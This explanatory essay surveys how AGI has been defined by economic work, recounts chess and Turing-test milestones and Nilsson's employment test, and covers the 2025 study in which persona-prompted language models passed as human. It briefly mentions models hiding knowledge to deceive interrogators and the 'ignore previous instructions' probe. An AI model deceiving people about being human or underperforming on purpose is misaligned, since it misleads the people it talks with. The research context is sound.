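# Defining AGI by economic tasks, and how the definitions change as AI improves

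## What it means to define AGI by work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of ability that a human has, whereas narrow AI, such as a chess program or a route planner, does one kind of thing. Most people who use the term would accept that much, but they disagree about how much ability is enough. Under economic definitions, a system counts as AGI when it can do most, or some stated share, of the work that people do for pay. These definitions appear in company charters, surveys of AI researchers and forecasts for policymakers.

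In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with the release of its model Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilise the balance of power between states. He used the term for AI that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise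 need a human mind.

That last condition matters most. Gubrud cared whether such a system could replace human brains in tasks like running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. He did not care whether it resembled a brain, and he wrote that it need not be conscious or have any competence its job doesn't call for. He focused on replacement because he thought people, rather than materials or machinery, limit how much a country can produce and how fast it can arm. People get tired, make mistakes, go home, and sometimes refuse to take part in a senseless war. So the first definition of AGI was already based on the replacement of labour, because that was what worried Gubrud.

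Few people seem to have noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Around 2002 two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a less provocative title. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, who also worked on the book, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said Gubrud had used the term "in passing".

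When the term was revived, it had little to do with jobs. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used it for research that, unlike most AI work, aimed directly at general intelligence in the short term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name was a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone else's research. On either account, the term set one kind of research apart from the rest, which didn't require a threshold for what counts as AGI. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

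### Eleven words in a charter

A company whose mission is to build AGI has more use for a threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter set one and again defined AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later writers keep returning to this definition, though most of its words leave something unspecified.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that a worker operates step by step, but it doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. If a lawyer has a system draft a contract and then spends ten minutes checking it, it is unclear whether the work counts as the system's or the lawyer's. Because "systems" is plural, a few thousand specialised programs might qualify together, though it would be strange to call them general.

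The charter's word "outperform" means to do better, but paraphrases tend to lose that meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted under its authors' direction, restates the charter's test as work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a single-author preprint, groups the charter with definitions that require human-level work at lower cost, though the charter doesn't mention cost. If a system exactly matched a bookkeeper's performance at twice the price, its work would count towards AGI under the RAND wording but not under the preprint's. It would not count under the charter's wording either, unless speed or stamina counts as performance.

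"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of all tasks, jobs, hours or wages. "Economically valuable work" presumably means paid work, which excludes cooking dinner for one's own children. It includes physical work such as roofing, nursing and driving a lorry, since the charter does not exempt it.

OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. The charter's definition later became important in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI.

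### What every economic definition has to settle

The choices the charter leaves open arise in any definition of AGI by work, and whoever applies the definition later has to make the ones its author did not. Aguilera Briones describes these choices as hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

- Which tasks count. The list of them, with weights, is the task basket. A job is more than its listed tasks, so a machine might do every task on the list and still be unable to hold the job. Surveys that ask AI researchers about tasks and then about occupations get answers decades apart.
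- What weight each task gets. If every task counts once, a rare one matters as much as a common one. Weighting by hours or by wages changes the total without any change in the machine.
- Which year's economy supplies the basket. This is the base year. Economies shed tasks once machines take them over, so one system can do a large share of some past year's work and a small share of today's.
- Which humans set the standard: a typical worker, a trained professional, or the best in the field.
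- At what cost and how reliably. A system that gets nine tax returns in ten right might beat an accountant on average and still be one that nobody would leave alone with the files.
- Whether physical work is in the basket.
- Whether the test is capability (what a system could do if someone used it) or deployment (what employers and clients in fact have it do).

Once a definition answers all of these questions, "the share of work that AI can do" becomes a number, an automation fraction, that someone could in principle compute. A comparison shows that few published definitions answer them all.

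| Definition | Share of work | Human standard | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Essentially any phase of industry or war that needs a human mind | The human brain | Only the part that needs a mind | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most" | "Humans" | Not excluded | Not stated |
| Threshold common in risk forecasting, as Aguilera Briones reports it | Over 90% of the economic roles of 2025 | Not stated | Not excluded | Not stated |
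| METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that tests AI models | The vast majority, including months-long projects | Expert | Excluded | Not stated |
| "Top-human-expert-dominating AI", as Sarma and colleagues report it | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | Excluded | Set aside: the system has adequate resources |

The forecasters' threshold is the most explicit of these definitions about which work it covers. It sets a share, a unit and a base year. It is also a measure of capability, because it depends on whether AI could feasibly do the work rather than on whether AI has been adopted to do it. Two people could still disagree about whether the same system meets the threshold, if one compares it with a median employee and the other with a good one.

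People who confuse capability with deployment can argue for years without actually disagreeing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when products and workflows use it, and when it shows up in productivity or employment figures. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Sector-wide productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right, as the RAND paper notes.

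The distinction between feasibility and adoption is clear in theory but hard to apply. Aguilera Briones observes that it is hard to establish whether a system could do a job unless somebody deploys it. A laboratory can test a model on a thousand tasks from a job description, but the unwritten parts of the job emerge when a firm hands the job over.

### For and against

One attraction of economic definitions is that an outsider can check whether a machine does the payroll without settling whether it understands payroll, which philosophers can dispute indefinitely. Gubrud's definition doesn't depend on consciousness, so it works equally well for readers who think machines could have minds and for readers who find the idea absurd. Another attraction is that economic definitions measure something people have reason to care about. If AGI matters because of what it will do to livelihoods, production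 or military power, a test by work measures those effects directly, while a puzzle score is at best a proxy for them.

Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a mental property. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to scale, without matching what the worker's mind does. It can also match human thinking in an area where nobody is paid to work, and an economic definition would miss it. Such definitions also depend on laws and prices. If a regulator requires a licensed human signature on every diagnosis, deployment stays low, and a definition based on deployment would not count the system as AGI, though it might count the same system as AGI in another country. Cheaper electricity could also bring the system within a cost threshold without any change in its abilities.

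Definitions based on economic outcomes take this approach furthest. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. A company could presumably reach the profit figure with a narrow product that sold extremely well.

The objection considerably weakens definitions of AGI by deployment or by profit. It does much less damage to a definition by capability, which can stipulate a price and ignore licensing law. But a definition by capability gives up part of what made the approach attractive, because anyone can look up employment and wages, whereas what a system could do if firms reorganised around it and the law allowed it has to be estimated. That estimate depends on which tests somebody chose to run.

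### Other places to put the threshold

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, grades systems separately on how well and how widely they perform. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The performance scale starts at "No AI" and rises through Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a Superhuman one beats every skilled person. The paper rates autonomy on its own scale, so a system can rate highly on ability while a person still directs it, which the charter's wording does not allow.

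"Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, as Emerging. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciated the definition as practical and empirical. Like Gubrud's, it considers what a system does rather than how it does it. Grading systems by level avoids the argument over a single threshold for AGI, but the paper does not specify which tasks to test, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmarks. The charter has largely the same gaps.

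Other researchers define AGI without reference to work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult across the mental abilities that psychologists test, such as reasoning and memory. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not prepared for. Some people refuse to set a threshold at all. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in 2024, when he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

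### Moving the goalposts

With so many definitions of AGI in use, people often accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the criterion after an attempt has met it so that the attempt no longer counts.

Sceptics are usually the ones accused of shifting the definition. Musser writes that when programs beat people at chess and then at Go, and when chatbots began to talk, researchers redrew the boundary each time to keep machines on the far side of it. He adds that the leading AI companies are now trying to collapse that boundary. The same accusation applies to anyone who lowers a threshold so that a failed attempt counts as a success, or who drops the threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

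The best example of lowering the standard for AGI is the removal of physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked for a machine that could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Mitchell in Scientific American, once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. There is a decent argument for the change, since nobody thinks a paralysed mathematician lacks general intelligence, but the tasks removed were also the ones machines kept failing.

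The timing of a change isn't enough to tell whether the change was a mistake. Aguilera Briones would look for a public record of what somebody revised, who revised it and why. But this assumes that the original definition was clear, and economic definitions often weren't. If a system did nearly all office work but no roofing, critics could accuse someone who called it AGI of quietly dropping manual labour from the definition, and accuse someone who denied it was AGI of adding manual labour to save their case, though both could quote the charter in their defence.

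## Chess and the Turing test as earlier milestones

People accused each other of moving the goalposts in AI decades before anyone defined AGI by economic tasks. Two common examples are chess and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Both were measurable proxies for a general ability to think, and people had written down what success at each would mean before any machine succeeded.

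### What chess was supposed to show

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave a talk in March 1949 that he published the next year as *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He thought chess was a good place to start, partly because its moves and goal are precisely defined, and partly because most people believed that playing it well takes thinking. He wrote that a machine that solved the problem would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking. Deep Blue got both reactions almost fifty years later.

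In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They appear to have reasoned that there are too many possible games of chess for anyone to check them all, so a good player has to know where to look. If a program could learn where to look in chess, the same skill ought to help it with other hard problems.

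Simon and Newell had gone further the year before, in a lecture that Simon delivered. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. The chess prediction was off by thirty years. They admitted that their evidence was thin. It consisted of a program that proved theorems, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that knew the rudiments of chess. They also expected machines, in a "visible future" that they didn't date, to handle as wide a range of problems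 as people had applied their minds to, which is close to what people now call AGI.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, guessed that no program built only for chess would be able to beat every human player. This was one of ten questions and speculations about AI, and he warned that he might change his mind about them. The best chess programs of the time played like good amateurs. Hofstadter wrote that some programs might eventually beat anyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and as moody as people. Such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to step outside whatever system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a chessboard. He was persuaded partly by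 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, who argued that experts see at a glance what kind of position they are in, and that programs without this ability would never reach the top.

Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence, so one champion program that could do nothing else would be enough to refute him.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of its match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, but lost the match. An improved version beat him 3½–2½ in a six-game rematch in May 1997.

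The core of the program was a search. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for as far as time allowed. It scored the position at the end of each line by adding up features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards, taking the highest available score wherever it had the move and the lowest wherever the opponent did, on the assumption that the opponent would play well. Finally, it played the move with the highest resulting score.

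The difficulty is the number of lines, or possible sequences of moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) means about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, lines, and looking twelve ahead means more than 3 × 10¹⁸. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed over 500 years to search twelve half-moves this way. But a program can skip most lines without affecting its choice of move. If it has already found a better move, it can reject one that loses a rook without checking the opponent's other replies. If it examines moves in the best possible order, the number of lines falls to roughly twice its square root, and searching twelve half-moves takes about twenty seconds at Deep Blue's speed. Real programs never order the moves perfectly, but players in the match had about three minutes a move on average, and Deep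 Blue followed forcing lines much deeper.

Most of this power came from 480 custom chips. Their designer, Hsu (1999), recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if he made an existing type of chess machine about a thousand times faster. Simon and Newell had hoped to find out how people choose what to look at, which Hsu's experiment mostly did not address.

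A computer's chess moves could still look like judgement to its opponent. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov dated his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to 4:45 p.m. on 10 February 1996, when Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he might have played on instinct. But a search deep enough to find that the pawn would be won back will produce the same move without instinct.

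### What people then said about chess

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Kasparov lost the rematch. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times after the 1996 match, in a report that also ran as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he now thought one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He said that ten years of progress in chess programs had persuaded him. In his book he had treated chess as a creative pursuit on a par with composing music or writing literature, but now he put those two above it, because they "require a soul".

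Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, returned to the book at about the same time in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and wrote that events had "thoroughly disproved" its guess about chess. Deep Blue produced extraordinarily good moves but could not explain what checkmate was, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Yet he thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about something deeper, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program beat people at that too, and a year later one did. But the match was never much evidence for the point if a loss by Kasparov would not have counted against it. Deep Blue's inability to answer the question about the bishop is better evidence.

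In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after the rematch, Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his AI class it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. He agreed with the sceptics that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece or chat about the game afterwards. But he rejected the popular argument that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron isn't. If a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied, we call it insight because she is unaware of doing it. We would call the same process blind in a computer because we could see it working through the list. He concluded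 that Deep Blue was "a 'little bit' intelligent", and that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

Hofstadter and McDermott used the same comparison with flying to reach opposite conclusions, and it's hard to find a fact about the machine they disagreed on. Deep Blue thought about chess if "thinking" means getting the result, as "flying" means staying in the air. But if thinking means getting the result in something like the way people do, Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without thinking.

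Simon stuck to his criterion. According to The Spokesman-Review, he told the same reporter that he had not expected computers to match people through brute force, but said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." His reason was that Deep Blue, like a human player, discards useless possibilities instead of checking everything. This comparison seems generous, because Deep Blue discarded many lines after a comparison of scores had shown that they could not matter, which is different from a player dismissing a move at a glance. Simon had been right that a machine would win, but the win supported his ideas about how people think much less than he had hoped.

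The argument about computer chess went on for years. In *Higher Games*, an essay in MIT Technology Review, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether machines could now think as well as the smartest people or chess had turned out to be "not such a deep game after all". He lists two later matches, in 2002 and 2003, in which world-class players could only draw with computers, and calls the continued quibbling pathetic. He is right that by then nobody could seriously dispute who was better at chess, but that doesn't answer his question.

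### Turing's game and his forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, people would have to settle it by opinion poll, which is absurd. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass for the person, and has to say which is which. The interrogator can ask about anything, from poetry to arithmetic, and Turing expected a well-prepared machine to get some sums wrong on purpose.

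Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing. Such a machine would fool at least three interrogators in ten. Turing offered this figure only as a prediction, though people often treat it as the test's pass mark.

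Turing also made a less well-known prediction that by the end of the twentieth century, educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He expected the meaning of "thinking" to broaden to include machines, whereas those who complain about moving goalposts usually say that people narrow it to exclude machines.

### The 2025 experiment

Many people tried to build a machine that could pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, were the first to report success in a controlled version of Turing's three-party game. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system on a split screen, then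 said which was human and why. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

In earlier experiments, interrogators often talked to a single partner and said whether it was human. In one such test, GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time. The three-party game should be harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In previous three-party tests, people picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

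Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background such as recent news. The other set also gave it a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes a few words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives each system's win rate, or how often the interrogator took it for the human.

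| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen had registered in advance that a model would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both models passed in both groups. With minimal instructions, they passed only among the Prolific workers. Turing's figure would have been more lenient, since a system that fools three in ten has a win rate of 30%. On the combined results, both models reach that even without the persona. ELIZA, a program some sixty years old, comes within three points of 30% among the Prolific workers.

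An experiment in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar outcome. Its researchers expected Finnish language and culture to make the test harder for the machine, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which met the criterion set in advance. However, 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges were somewhat better than chance.

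### Gullible judges and cheap tricks

One old objection to the test is that people readily see a mind where there isn't one, so fooling them proves little. ELIZA is the usual example, and Jones and Bergen included it to check for this. It won 23% of its games, and would have won half if the interrogators had been guessing, so they could generally tell a person from a poor imitation. Winning 23% is still a lot for such a simple program, but many of the people it fooled were judging it against the polite chatbots of 2025. They found ELIZA rude or sarcastic, and didn't think an AI would be.

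A second objection is that the models won by imitation and tricks. This is partly right, since a few lines of instructions about slang and short replies raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, and interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't fully explain the wins, because in every game the machine has to seem more human than an actual human. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win only half the time. GPT-4.5 won nearly three-quarters of its games, so it must have fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did. Its win rate therefore reflects what the interrogators expected of a person as well as what the machine could do.

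The interrogators also asked few of the questions that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Not knowing something that any AI would know was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 therefore had to hide most of what it knew, which is far more than the skill at arithmetic that Turing's machine had to hide. Interrogators were right most often when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few of them tried this. Experts given an hour might have caught the machine much more often.

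Jones and Bergen concede that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence. They say that, at its core, it shows whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That is quite close to an economic test for work that consists of short conversations with strangers, although a helpdesk worker also has to give the right answers.

### Refusing credit, or learning about the task

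The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credits the best-known joke about it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, calls the effect an odd paradox in her book *Machines Who Think*. Once somebody solves a problem, people no longer see it as a sign of intelligence, and the solution becomes part of some other field, which leaves AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Software that reads printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now an office tool. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, said in 2002 that once people can see how a system works, they say it's just computation.

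People may downgrade an ability once a machine acquires it because they want to keep a special place for human beings, or because they have learned something about the task. People who are brilliant at chess tend to be able to do many other things, so it was natural to suppose that chess needs broad ability. Machines that play brilliantly but can do nothing else showed that it does not.

For chess, the second reading mostly holds up. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not explain what checkmate was. Anyone who had believed that championship chess requires general intelligence had to give up that belief, however they felt about machines. The complaint about blind search is better evidence of a refusal to credit machines with intelligence, because it would count against any machine whose workings we could inspect.

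The Turing test is harder to explain in this way. GPT-4.5 also writes code and summarises contracts, and it needed only a short set of instructions to play a shy teenager in the test, so people can't dismiss it as a single-purpose machine, as they did Deep Blue. They can fairly say they learned that five minutes of small talk with untrained judges is an easier test than it seemed. Test designers openly revise their tests in response to such lessons, as with the successive versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The interrogators' choice of questions may also reflect the AI effect. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now regard social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and numbers. But the interrogators were trying to identify a machine, so their questions may not show what they think intelligence is.

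Hofstadter's later views make it difficult to see him as someone who simply refused to credit machines with intelligence. He had drawn his new line at music, but a program crossed that too. When he lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by a program called EMI, and Hofstadter asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty took the program's piece for the real Chopin. Instead of drawing another line, he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. In the 2023 interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat among the early blows to his beliefs and said that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people, an idea that terrified him.

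### Who had objected beforehand

Someone has moved the goalposts only if they stated a criterion and later changed it. Hofstadter did this publicly, while Simon kept his original criterion. Several of the best-known sceptics had never accepted chess or conversation as a test, so the charge doesn't apply to them.

In his 1965 RAND paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that success on narrow problems was no sign of progress towards general intelligence. If it were, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be getting closer to the moon. Deep Blue's later success is consistent with this argument, because it played chess well without having general intelligence. Dreyfus also emphasized how badly computers played chess at the time. This was a weaker argument, and in 1967 a program called MacHack beat him.

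The philosopher Ned Block challenged the Turing test in 1981 with an imaginary machine. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed, so it passes by looking up a suitable reply at each turn, although nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build this machine, because there are too many conversations to store, and GPT-4.5 doesn't work that way. Block's argument shows that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that any real machine that passes is unintelligent.

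John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, objected to both tests. In 1980 he challenged the Turing test by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. His objection to chess appeared in The Spokesman-Review more than a year before Kasparov lost the rematch. He called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and each position has a best move. A machine that plays it better than we do, he said, matters no more than a pocket calculator that adds better. He also said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He did not change this criterion after Kasparov lost, but under it no performance would be enough on its own, whether in chess or in a paid job.

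## Nilsson's employment test and the forecasts built on jobs and tasks

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005). To pass it, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson had worked on AI for more than forty years by then. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal.

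Nilsson reasoned that a machine with truly human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do, including jobs. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) explained that by jobs he meant every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management. He called the goal "human-level AI" and noted that other researchers used "artificial general intelligence" in somewhat the same sense.

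Nilsson wrote that human-level AI implies "at least" knowing how to build machines that can do what we now pay people to do. Using jobs as a test also requires the converse, that only a human-level machine could do them all. Hofstadter made a similar assumption about chess and was wrong. The assumption is much safer for all the jobs in an economy than for one game, but it is not safe for any single job.

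Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, whom Nilsson cites as critics of the Turing test, rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that the human level was in some ways too modest, since programs already beat people at many things, and that there is "no shortage of humans". Nilsson answered that machines would be cheaper than people, so there would always be a strong incentive to build them, and that scientists would keep modelling the brain to understand it.

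### Scoring the test

Nilsson proposed to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs "that can be acceptably performed by machines". This fraction would measure partial progress long before any machine could do every job, whereas the Turing test is usually treated as pass or fail. It is an early example of an automation fraction, with the job as its unit. "Acceptably" is a fairly low standard, since the machine doesn't have to outperform anyone.

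Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* describes as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 included geographer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and "maid and housekeeping cleaner". Foresight Institute points out that this last job covers more than the test of making coffee in a stranger's house.

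Suppose someone scored a machine on those 22 jobs and gave each job equal weight. At least eight are mainly manual: the cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, engine assembler and hand packer. A system without a body could therefore score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. Geographers would count as much as retail salespeople, although there are far more salespeople.

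Nilsson first required that programs be able to do the jobs, then added that employers need not have actually automated them. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes his suggestion to test instead "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". One reason he gave was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change is sensible, because a machine shouldn't be judged less capable for not doing a job that no longer exists, but it requires a way to test the capability.

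MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. But people design these exams for other people, so they don't test skills that almost every human candidate already has. A driving examiner, for example, has no reason to check whether the candidate can explain a late delivery to an angry customer. OpenAI's GDPval, a partial descendant of Nilsson's test, uses samples of professional work instead of licensing exams.

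Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". But no single human does all of them, so he was comparing machines with the entire workforce. MIRI concedes that this is a bit unfair, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. A machine that never slept could presumably train much faster. On this defence, a machine must be able to learn each job, but need not already know how to do it.

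### Teachable machines

Researchers could raise their score on the employment test by writing a separate program for each job, without building anything general. Nilsson's 2005 paper opposed that approach. He wanted general-purpose systems that would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Since 1995 he had argued for "habile" systems, which would learn to use software tools as people do. He thought AI researchers were putting too little effort into such systems compared with the effort they put into the tools.

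Nilsson's book gives some of the reasoning. In 1961 Marvin Minsky argued that a learning system can't handle very hard problems unless it first works through a graded series of easier ones, using the methods it learned on each to solve the next. Otherwise its designers must build in advanced abilities at the start or rely on something like evolution. Nilsson thought researchers had tried both alternatives and produced useful programs but not human-level AI. He compared Minsky's graded problems to Turing's proposal to program a child's mind and then educate it. Rodney Brooks had suggested that such a child would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

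Goertzel's "robot college student test" fits this approach better than a list of jobs does. To pass, a robot would have to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI describes the test as probably easier than Nilsson's.

Nilsson's fraction does not favour teachable machines, since 1,500 separate programs would score the same as one system that had learned 1,500 jobs. A challenge he set in 1996 deals with this better. He asked for a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. It would have to do, or learn to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. People in the building would inevitably ask for things its programmers had not thought of, so ready-made programs would not be enough.

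### Putting a date on it

Surveys of AI researchers used similar wording to ask when machines would reach this level. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, and its attendees may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do.

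*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that came closer to Nilsson's own measure. The survey asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks humans were then paid to do could feasibly be done by machines. The median answer was 21.5%, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of those tasks in 25 years and 99% of them in 50 years.

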